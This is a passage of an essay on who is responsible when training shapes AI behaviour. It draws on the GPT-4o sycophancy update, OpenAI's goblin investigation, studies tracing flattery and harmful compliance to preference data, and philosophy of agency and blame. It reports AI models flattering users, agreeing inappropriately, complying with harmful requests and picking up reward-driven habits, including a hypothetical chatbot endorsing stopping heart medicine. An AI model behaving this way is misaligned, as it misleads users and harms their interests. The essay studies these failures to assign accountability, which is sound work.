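Later research gives more reason to suspect memory. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models, including GPT-4o, messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so the effect on real users may differ. But if memory contributed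 to the flattery in April, part of the cause may have been the information the model was given about its users, and changing the reward would not have removed that information.

Even a proven diagnosis would not settle who should have foreseen the effect. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have known. OpenAI accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", but did not say whose job it had been to ask whether the new signal would encourage sycophancy.

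### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

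Mentions of goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. "Nerdy", one of the optional personalities that users could select in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The mentions should have been spread more evenly if they had simply reflected an internet trend. However, Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt alone could have accounted for some of them.

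OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing answers to the same task rules out that goblins simply appeared in tasks with higher scores. It doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or something that often came with them, such as jokes.

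This still didn't explain why goblins appeared in other conversations, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The company tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the behaviour had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

Reusing the model's answers could then reinforce the habit. Developers sometimes take answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for that model, or a later one, to imitate. If the rewarded answers contain goblins, the examples will too, and a model trained on them will produce more goblins for the next round. After that, deleting the original reward doesn't remove the habit. OpenAI searched the training examples for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many goblins and gremlins,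 as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that the model must not talk about such creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder names OpenAI as its only source, so its report doesn't independently confirm the findings.

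The evidence is better than in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI published measurements for several steps. But the company again did not report retraining a model without the suspected reward. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but retiring it also removed the prompt that asked for playful language, so the fall doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether people or an automated grader judged how nerdy the answers were. If people did, some of them may have enjoyed the goblins. If a grader did, the wording of its instructions could be the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how that can happen. They chose 20 appealing values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked an AI model to write a scoring guide for each without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers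 that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When the team trained a small model on each guide, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% after training on guides for the opposite values. With 20 values picked at random, the effect was sometimes reversed.

A developer who rewards a playful style can expect some verbal tics, though hardly anyone could have predicted goblins in particular. OpenAI had known about this tic since November. Tracing the reward can't settle whether OpenAI should have found the cause before GPT-5.5 started training, because that depends on how much effort an apparently harmless habit deserved.

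### From the signal to the judgements behind it

Both of OpenAI's accounts stop at a reward signal. To get from there to individual judgements, an investigator could remove one comparison, retrain the reward model and see what changes, but doing this for every comparison would be far too expensive. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. The influence of a comparison $d$ is

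$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the reward model's error on that comparison, and its gradient $\nabla \ell(d)$ shows how the error changes as the model's internal settings change. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrains those settings. $L_{\text{val}}$ is the model's error on a separate set of judgements that the investigator trusts. If $\mathcal{I}(d)$ is positive, giving the comparison more weight would move the reward model away from the trusted judgements. The estimate can be very close in simple cases. In the earlier example of 60 votes against 40, removing one vote for flattery lowers the gap in reward from 0.405 to 0.389, and the same method predicts the new gap to three decimal places.

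Such precision isn't possible in large networks. Min and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons and reversed about 4% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer. They trained a reward model on the altered data and checked whether influence scores could identify the reversed labels. Given one reversed label and one untouched label, the method ranked the reversed one as more suspicious about 71% of the time, compared with about 60% for similar methods and 50% for guessing. This is useful for choosing which comparisons to inspect, but it would be poor grounds for accusing a particular annotator.

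The team also looked for real labels that favoured long answers regardless of quality. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. However, they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and called the other 15 ties, so a comparison can score as harmful even when the annotator chose well. The scores also depend on the trusted judgements, which someone has to select by hand. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the value of a comparison depends on the model, the training settings and the training objective as well as on the comparison itself. The same label could therefore matter in one company's model and make almost no difference in another's.

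Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, an openly published language model, to its training data, then retrained the model to check their findings. The model had learned to comply with some harmful requests after direct preference optimisation on 378,341 pairs of answers. For each pair, they measured how the model's internal activity differed between the preferred and rejected answers. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the difference between complying and refusing. Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and retraining with those pairs' labels reversed reduced it by 78%.

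This is direct evidence that the selected pairs caused much of the problem, which neither of OpenAI's accounts provides. But the pairs were labelled by GPT-4o, not by human annotators. It had graded answers from 20 language models against a written rubric. The trace led to individual judgements, but because a model made them, someone looking for a responsible person would next have to ask who wrote the rubric and who decided to rely on GPT-4o's grades.

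A developer can also look for patterns across a whole set of judgements. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. Its program represents the difference in meaning between two answers as a list of numbers, then breaks it down into a few recurring features. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a statistical model estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. With about four features per pair, the method captured 67% of a standard reward model's improvement over guessing. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a list of written principles. Developers could also make the reward model itself easier to examine. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse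 Autoencoder* (2025) describes one whose scores trace back to a small number of interpretable features.

Movva and colleagues found that datasets often reward opposite behaviours. On LMArena, a site where members of the public vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's comparisons, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. The team reversed up to 1,000 of the LMArena votes that most clearly went against refusals and retrained a reward model. Its score on a safety test, where guessing would earn 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its scores on other tests did not fall.

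A feature that predicts people's choices may not be their reason for choosing. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found a simpler explanation: sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalise sustainability even where it was relevant, and the annotators would have caused that penalty without being opposed to sustainability.

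### Did the reward start the habit?

OpenAI investigated both habits by looking at what had changed in training, which can explain why a habit grew but not necessarily where it began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models had reached at least 92% of their later score before any training on people's preferences, which researchers often blame for sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's largest increase on a test of agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, in a stage that used automatically checked rewards.

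Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found only weak support for blaming preferences. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The gap was smaller in data from LMArena and almost disappeared in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. But when LMArena users made moral claims that the researchers judged invalid, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage.

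Yang and colleagues' results don't rule out OpenAI's diagnosis of the GPT-4o update, because they tested small models and OpenAI was adding a new reward to a model it had already trained. But the results affect who should answer for sycophancy more generally. Yang and colleagues point out that blaming preferences directs attention to users, even though the developer chose the examples the model learned to imitate before any preference training. They also note that developers tend to benefit if flattery keeps people using a product.

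Preferences may still have contributed indirectly. Many of the examples that Yang and colleagues studied were written by other companies' models, which had gone through preference training. Flattery could therefore have spread as OpenAI's goblins did, from a reward into one model's answers and then into another model's training data. Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the sycophancy came from this source because the companies haven't published detailed training records.

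## Can the agent itself be the source of its choices?

When OpenAI looked for the cause of the goblins, it examined rewards, prompts and training examples, and nobody proposed holding the model responsible. A human thief's upbringing may explain a good deal about him, but most people trace responsibility for the theft no further back than the thief. If responsibility could stop at an AI agent in the same way, it would matter less who set $\beta$ or wrote the labelling instructions.

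To be the source of its choices, an agent must meet the requirement of sourcehood: its actions must originate in the agent in the right way, and not in someone who fixed its aims. An agent trained on a reward seems to fail this requirement almost by definition, since other people supply the reward. Sripada argues for this view in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*.

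### Cheese and grapes

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching cheese and nothing for reaching grapes. It may end up with the grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where the cheese is. But if it knows where each action leads and makes no mistakes, it will go for the cheese every time. Now suppose that the cheese stands for something bad and the grapes for something good. The argument runs as follows:

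1. Something other than the agent fixes its reward function in advance. For a machine this is a designer, and for an animal it is biology.
2. An agent that acts knowingly and competently can select only what its reward function favours.
3. The agent cannot revise the function by learning, because the function is the standard by which learning counts as improvement.
4. An agent with a bad reward function therefore can't knowingly and competently do good instead, and can't learn its way to a better function. So it is not morally responsible for the bad things it does.

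Sripada admits that the last step rests on intuition, but he thinks the intuition is unusually clear here because it concerns one identifiable part of the agent. The argument from reward functions is also supposed to work without the premises of two older arguments against moral responsibility. Peter van Inwagen's argument starts from the laws of nature and the distant past, which nobody controls. Galen Strawson's requires that a person who is responsible for an act also be responsible for the desires behind it, which leads to a regress.

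Sripada considers the objection that real agents face far more situations than one choosing between cheese and grapes, and that they may plan and deliberate. He replies that a larger world does not remove the constraint. He also argues that making the agent sometimes ignore its learned policy at random only makes it harder to predict.

Moral reasoning looks more promising. An agent might be rewarded for doing whatever morality requires and work out the details itself. It could start with the principle that it may deceive others for its own benefit, ask whether it could will everyone to act on that principle, conclude that it could not, and give the principle up. But another agent, rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require, could reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, and the conclusion would not affect what it did.

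The most technical objection compares rewards with the starting beliefs of a Bayesian, someone who updates probabilities as evidence arrives. Two Bayesians with very different starting beliefs will converge on the truth if they see enough evidence, provided neither ruled it out at the start. Experience might correct a bad starting reward in the same way. Sripada replies that this compares the wrong parts. Beliefs correspond to the agent's policy, because both change with learning. The reward function corresponds to the measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Experience will improve her forecasts, but it won't change the rule used to score them.

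### When people supply the reward

RLHF appears to contradict the first premise, since nobody writes the whole reward function in advance. Sripada considers a similar case, in which an agent learns which of several reward functions to adopt. Sripada replies that the agent needs a standard for choosing among them, and that this standard is a higher-order reward function that somebody else fixed.

In RLHF, the matching standard is the reward model's training objective, which is to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Although the reward function is learned, this objective is fixed. Engineers choose it before training, and neither the reward model nor the policy can revise it.

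But this objective doesn't favour any particular behaviour. In the earlier example, 60 votes in 100 for flattery and a $\beta$ of 0.1 gave a chatbot that flattered 98.3% of the time. If 60 of the votes had gone to candour instead, the same formula and $\beta$ would have given one that flattered 1.7% of the time. Whoever fixed the reward for cheese decided what the agent would pursue, whereas an engineer who fixes a reward model's objective leaves that to the annotators, the labelling instructions and the base model. Sripada's reply therefore shows that something is always fixed in advance, but not that the person who fixed it is the source of the agent's aims.

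Learning the reward function from human feedback doesn't make the agent the source of its choices. A program fits the reward model to people's choices, and the policy then receives scores that are as fixed for it as a hand-written rule. A partial exception arises when feedback and training run in a loop, as in the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, because the policy's behaviour influences which clips people compare and so affects its later rewards. A child's tantrums can similarly change a household's rules without the child having judged the old rules wrong.

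Sripada's account of people already allows for learned rewards. His example is someone who comes to love the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he innately likes displays of athleticism and time with his father and friends. The Lions then become rewarding in themselves. The basis on which the fan forms such attachments is fixed in advance, and Sripada uses "prespecified reward function" as shorthand for it.

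Sripada's second premise needs correcting for RLHF. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal policy in the flattery example gives the candid reply 40% of the time, even though the reward model scores it lower. The policy does this without ignorance or error, because it is the exact solution to the problem the developer set. The KL penalty therefore allows an agent to competently give a reply that its reward model scores lower. Sripada could reply that the whole objective, including the penalty, binds the agent, and that a fixed mixture of replies is no more the agent's own choice than a fixed reply would be. That seems right, but then the reward function is only part of what binds the agent.

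The assumption that a trained policy aims at reward at all is less secure. Turner argues, as described earlier, that reward shapes a network's habits without becoming its goal, and the CoinRun agent skilfully ran past the coin that was its only source of reward. Sripada could attribute this to ignorance, since the agent had learned a false estimate of what running to the end was worth. That reply works only if better information would have changed what the agent did. A chatbot might learn to describe accurately what its reward model scored highly and still follow some other habit it picked up in training. It would then knowingly and competently do something its reward function didn't favour, and the second premise would be false.

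A fallback argument is that any aims the policy has came from training it didn't choose. This is true, but it doesn't excuse the agent without a further principle. Strawson's principle would be enough, but the argument was supposed to work without it.

The argument also applies to people if they are reinforcement learners. Sripada finds it plausible that they are, though he calls it an open empirical question, and he accepts that we would then not be truly responsible for what we do. Someone who is sure that people are sometimes to blame can instead conclude that, if humans are reinforcement learners, a fixed reward function doesn't rule out responsibility in humans or machines.

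### Aims that someone else put there

Other philosophers start from the history of an agent's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out an argument by Derk Pereboom in which a person commits murder in four cases. In the first, manipulators stimulate her brain from moment to moment, but she still acts on her own desires. In the second, they program her psychology long in advance and let her live a seemingly normal life until the day of the murder. In the third, strict childhood indoctrination produces the same character. In the fourth, she grows up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

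Pereboom holds that the woman with the stimulated brain is clearly not responsible. He then argues that each case is like the one before it in every way that matters, because in all four her action traces back entirely to conditions beyond her control. He concludes that she isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

An agent trained with RLHF partly resembles both of Pereboom's middle cases. Its developers shape its dispositions and then leave it to act, as the programmers do, but they shape them through the approval and disapproval of many people, which is more like an upbringing. Pereboom would excuse the agent whichever case it resembled more.

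In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, someone plans the entire life of a man called Ernie before he exists, by designing the fertilised egg he grows from, and never interferes with him afterwards. Mele contends that Ernie is not free, and that ordinary people in a determined world do not differ from him in any relevant respect. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, distinguishes four ways of reading the argument and concludes that none of them threatens compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do.

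Compatibilists have two main replies. Some accept that a thoroughly manipulated person can be responsible. Harry Frankfurt, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator may give someone a new character and the person will then be responsible for acting on it. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether those are natural forces or other people's designs. If he is right, being trained is no excuse for an AI agent. Its responsibility would depend on whether it has the right psychology now, which for Frankfurt includes wanting to be moved by some of its desires and not by others. Language models can write fluently about conflicts between desires, but that is weak evidence that they have them, since they learned from text by people who do.

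Other compatibilists think a person's responsibility depends partly on their history, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. They can excuse the manipulated person and still blame the ordinary one, as long as they can say which histories excuse a person.

### What would make an aim the agent's own?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä apply the historical view to robots. Most arguments against robot responsibility pick a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they'll build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä grant that robots could have all of these capacities, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on values, but claim that robots may still not be responsible, because engineers gave them those capacities.

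Mele describes a philosopher, Ann, who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to instill Ann's values in Beth. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her new life whenever she thinks it over. Mele says that only Ann is autonomous, although the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

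On this account, Beth lacks a history in which her values were her own and she could have given them up. Mele calls an attitude practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could give it up. Such an attitude counts as compelled unless she made it unsheddable herself. If an agent came into existence with such attitudes, they would also be compelled, though it had no earlier values to override. Hakli and Mäkelä treat a robot's reward function as an attitude of this kind. A robot can learn a great deal that its designers never foresaw, but it needs some objective before it will do or learn anything, and it can't shed that objective.

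One objection is that genes and upbringing fix human aims too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of determination matters, and they contrast robots with a tyrannical soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows sick of killing, and ends up a peace activist. But they also say that an attitude can be compelled even if no person caused it. By that standard, people seem to have compelled attitudes too, since nobody chose to dislike pain or to need company, and hardly anyone could stop. Their account is much more convincing as a diagnosis of a common intuition, which is how they present it, than as a proof.

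This argument also fits a trained policy less neatly than a robot that consults a reward function while acting. Developers normally use the reward model in training and then run the policy without it. The agent can't be stuck with an attitude that was never part of it, but it may well be stuck with the habits it learned from the reward. Experiments are needed to find out how firmly those habits are fixed, which could differ from one habit to the next.

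Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on what an agent can shed. He compares a machine's design to covert manipulation, in which a victim acts on his own beliefs and desires but someone else planted them. He argues that a design has to work this way because its purpose is to assure the makers that the machine will pursue their goal. In his view, randomness doesn't make the machine the source of its choices, because it never chose to let chance decide. The ability to rewrite its own code doesn't either, because it would judge every revision by the standards of its original design.

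That last reply may disqualify the mercenary as well as the machine, since both start from inherited standards. He also had to judge his old life by values he already had, and some of them presumably came from the same childhood.

Courtenage allows one exception: a design might be so general that it left the machine free enough to be responsible, such as a robot told only to make humans happy by being happy itself and to learn the details from happy people. He doesn't say how general the design would have to be. RLHF resembles such a design in that developers use it when they can't specify what they want, but the training can still tightly control what the agent does. In the flattery example, training determined nearly every reply, so the agent didn't get to decide what the designer had left open.

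But this weakens the comparison with manipulation. Beth's dean knew what he wanted her to value, whereas no one in the example wanted what the chatbot ended up doing. In that way, the chatbot's history is closer to a careless upbringing than to manipulation. An upbringing can produce a responsible adult, so we need to ask what a child does with an upbringing that the chatbot doesn't do with its history.

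The historical compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. People make the process their own by coming to see themselves, on suitable evidence, as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame. A child usually begins to see herself this way because her parents treat her as answerable before she fully is. If annotators preferred apologetic answers, training would teach an AI agent to write that it takes responsibility for its mistakes, whether or not anything in the agent corresponded to those words. The statement would therefore be weak evidence that the agent sees itself as responsible.

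### Agency, blame and the makers' share

A company that says "the model decided to do it" may mean that the model is an agent, that the model is to blame, or that the company is less to blame. The first claim has the strongest case, but it does little to support the other two.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) deliberately defines agency broadly, to distinguish the simplest agents from things that aren't agents at all. On his account, a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs for the sake of what they make possible later. An image classifier doesn't qualify, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A program that learns to play Atari games does. If a move earns nothing but leads to a position from which the program expects 10 points, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the learning algorithm calculates the move's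 value as $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. It then raises its old estimate towards that figure, so credit for later points spreads back to the moves that made them possible. Butlin counts the program as an agent even after its engineers stop it from learning, because what it learned earlier still explains how it acts.

Chatbots are harder to classify. Butlin denies that a base model is an agent, because its predictions during training never affected what text it saw next. In RLHF, each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, and the reward depends on the whole answer. If each word counts as an output, the chatbot seems to pass the test. If the whole answer counts as one output and doesn't affect the next prompt, then training only teaches the system which option gets the most reward, and Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. An agent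 trained on long tasks passes either way, because what it does at one step, such as deleting a file, changes what it finds at the next.

Oddly, this test implies that a chatbot trained by direct preference optimisation, which usually uses a fixed set of comparisons, might not be an agent even if it behaved exactly like a chatbot that was. Butlin accepts the equivalent result for a system that learns to copy an agent's behaviour from examples, because he thinks agency depends on history as well as present abilities. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further for systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead, saying it may be reasonable to describe them as acting for reasons.

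*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) pays less attention to how a machine learned. It counts a machine as an agent if people can reasonably explain its behaviour by reasons the machine gives, as well as by its circuitry. For example, a household robot might leave the dishes unwashed and say that water will worsen the rust in its joints. If it can routinely give such reasons for what it does, its owner can treat it as an agent, even if she could have predicted everything from its code. Hooker accepts that such an agent may not be responsible, if responsibility requires that it could have chosen otherwise.

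Courtenage reports that Floridi and Sanders also separate agency from blame. In their view, an artificial agent can be the source of morally good or bad actions because it interacts, adapts and could have acted differently, but people can't blame it because it lacks the psychology that blame requires. Someone who accepts this view could call an agent's deletion of a stranger's files a moral wrong without having to resent the agent.

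To be blameworthy, an agent would at least have to respond to moral reasons. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, argue that reinforcement learners, unlike systems that only follow programmed logic, acquire abilities through something like practice, as people do. They leave open whether any such system understands why one strategy works better than another or merely gets better at earning reward. Even if a system did understand this and could correct itself in light of reasons, that would make it responsible only in the way a skilled chess player is responsible for her moves, because responding to moral reasons takes a further ability.

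Christian List is more optimistic, and he argues from the example of companies. People blame a company for dumping waste in a river, although the company has no feelings of its own. If a suitably organised group can be responsible, perhaps a machine with the same functions can be too. Courtenage agrees, for the same reason, that responsibility doesn't require consciousness, but he thinks companies have a kind of control that machines lack. A company's board consists of people whose values don't all come from its founding documents, and they can change the company's goals because of their own beliefs. A machine's users and developers aren't part of the machine in this way. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) asks whether people and robots together could form a group that bears responsibility, which would have human members as a company does. The company that trained the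 agent is already a group of the kind Courtenage holds responsible.

Even if some future agent met every condition for blame, its makers could still be as blameworthy as before. If two people plan a burglary, the guilt of one doesn't reduce the guilt of the other. *Robot Criminals*, an article in favour of criminal liability for some robots, likewise argues that convicting a robot would not absolve its manufacturers, trainers or owners, and might help to identify which of them were culpable.

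An independent decision by someone else can reduce a person's share of responsibility. Parents usually aren't responsible for what their son does at forty, partly because they no longer have much control over it. A developer that runs its own model normally has a great deal of control. It can read the logs, change the instructions, retrain the model or take it offline, and it keeps those powers even if the model becomes a better candidate for blame.

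## What do reward designers and algorithm developers answer for?

A company that can retrain its model or take it offline has a lot of control over it, but it acts through employees with different jobs. Suppose a man hopes to stop taking his heart medicine, and a chatbot that has learned to please people tells him he is right to stop. One employee decided to reward answers that users liked, another set $\beta$, and another chose the tests the model had to pass. Each can truthfully say that the others' decisions mattered too. Each employee's responsibility depends on what they could influence and what they knew or should have known.

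### What reward designers control

Reward designers set the criteria, the instructions and the weights of the signals. They also select the annotators and may decide how to test the model. These decisions don't fully determine what the model will do, but responsibility doesn't require complete control. A teacher who sets an exam largely decides what her pupils revise, even though she doesn't write their answers.

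Suppose a designer combines two signals, one for correctness and one for how much users like an answer. For a given question, the candid reply scores 0.4 points higher on correctness, and the flattering reply scores 1 point higher on liking. If correctness gets 80% of the weight, the candid reply leads by $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.12$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model that gives each reply half the time, the trained model gives the flattering reply 23% of the time. If correctness gets only 60% of the weight, the flattering reply leads by 0.16 and the model gives it 83% of the time. The annotators' and users' judgements are the same in both cases, and only the designer's weights differ. In choosing them, she decides how much correctness to give up for approval, which is a value judgement even if she found the weights by trial and error.

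Her choice of annotators matters in the same way. If she asks people with no medical training to compare medical answers and gives them no time to check facts, she can expect them to pick whichever answer sounds right, and they would still have done what she asked. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) attribute some of language models' false statements to raters preferring inaccurate information that sounds better than the truth.

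Tests before release can reveal such effects to a designer only if they are independent of the reward. OpenAI normally tries a new model on a small group of users and checks measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on the same kind of rating. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, good ratings in the trial would have been a symptom of the problem, but the company took them as a reason to release the model.

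Somebody also has to decide which test results can stop a release. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

### What they should have foreseen

Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that developers owe their users a duty of care, which requires precautions against harms they can foresee from a product's likely uses. A food manufacturer has to guard against food poisoning, and a bicycle helmet maker has to make sure its helmets protect the head. People can fail in this duty by being reckless, like a driver who knows his brakes are bad, or negligent, like a driver who has never had his brakes checked.

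By 2025, reward designers could foresee that rewarding a model for high user ratings might teach it to flatter. In September 2024, seven months before the GPT-4o update, Clatterbuck and colleagues warned that an AI system whose reward depends on user ratings may learn to satisfy attitudes that don't serve its users' interests. OpenAI had funded their work. The people who worked on the update may not have read the warning, but the knowledge condition also covers what people should have known.

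*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who wrote with hindsight that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. A designer could cite this in her defence, since she can hardly be blamed for missing what nobody understands, but if she knows that a signal can fail in unknown ways, she has a reason to test widely before relying on it. The article also quotes Steven Adler, who hoped OpenAI would now have a test for every goal in its published guidelines. That is a modest standard, since the guidelines already discouraged flattery.

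A designer has a better defence when the failure is bizarre. Everyone in the field knows that reward hacking happens, but that wouldn't have led anyone to look for goblins. She might also foresee a failure but misjudge the harm. OpenAI said that it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much a year earlier, and flattery does more damage there than in a conversation about a holiday. So it seems fairer to ask whether she could have foreseen this kind of failure, how bad it might have been and how hard it would have been to check. For a product of this size, checking will often be justified. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If flattery seriously misled only one in a million of them, it would still mislead 500 people a week.

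On the facts OpenAI has published, negligence describes the GPT-4o release better than recklessness does. Staff knew of the general risk of flattery, but no tester had flagged it in this update. A designer who used users' ratings as a reward today without testing for flattery would have a much weaker excuse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that developers tend to call software bugs inevitable, but that other people start to call some of the same errors sloppy as tools and norms improve. It gives the example of a hypothetical system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time, whose developers can dismiss every wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%. A company could similarly say that any model trained on human approval will flatter somebody. That might excuse a single reply, but it wouldn't excuse releasing the model without measuring how often it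 flatters.

### The engineer who sets β

Algorithm developers include the engineer who configures a product's training and the researcher who published the method that engineer uses. The engineer's technical decisions determine whose preferences prevail. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, one value of $\beta$ kept the annotators' proportions and another nearly eliminated the candid reply. Training for longer can have much the same effect as lowering $\beta$, if the results of Gao and colleagues hold generally.

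The rule for combining labels can also silence a minority. Suppose the engineer sends each comparison to five annotators from the same divided population and keeps only the majority verdict to reduce noise. At least three of the five will favour flattery about 68% of the time, so the reward model learns from a 68–32 split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the chance of a candid reply falls from about one in 59 to about one in 2,100. Majority voting has removed errors if the disagreement was mostly carelessness, but it has overruled two-fifths of the annotators if they really wanted different things. She can't tell from the votes which has happened, so she has to judge what the disagreement means.

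*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* lists the choice of training settings among the places where a harm can begin. Developers commonly run training many times with different settings and keep the model that scores best on some measure. If that measure is average approval, they will tend to select more flattering models, even if they never think about flattery.

She clearly meets the control condition for these choices. She may know little about the comparisons, but she can learn a lot by training with two values of $\beta$ and reading a few hundred replies from each model. Her ignorance excuses her only if she had no time or authority to do this. If a manager set the deadline and told her to maximise approval, the manager answers for much of the result.

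### The researcher who published the method

The researcher doesn't choose the engineer's data, set her $\beta$ or release her product. In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf apply a scheme for such cases, the Software Responsibility Attribution System (SRAS), which recommends one of two models based on features of the software. Under the Fixed History Model, developers have limited responsibility for what others do with their software. The paper's example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Its makers have little responsibility for the programs people write with it. Under the Chained History Model, responsibility extends back to the original developers. This model suits software that compares DNA samples, because it has one purpose and handles sensitive data.

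The table gives the results for AI. When different people design an AI system and train it for a particular job, the scheme applies to the designer.

| Feature | Model it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Neither | AI developers don't write AI to manage hardware |
| Risk | Chained | AI changes as it takes in new information |
| Sensitivity of the data | Chained | The developer chooses and cleans the training data |
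| Control over, or knowledge of, future users | Chained | The developer has little control over who acquires the AI |
| General or special purpose | Fixed | The AI in question is general-purpose |

Grodzinsky and colleagues call this analysis cursory, and they give no rule for weighing features that conflict. The analysis also applies less well to a researcher who publishes only a method. She chose no training data, so the reason in that row doesn't apply to her.

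In the row about future users, a developer who has less control over users has more responsibility. This is compatible with the control condition, despite the apparent contradiction, if the responsibility is for the decision to release. The developer controls whether to publish, in what form and with what warnings, and she has more reason to take care over those choices because she can't control later uses.

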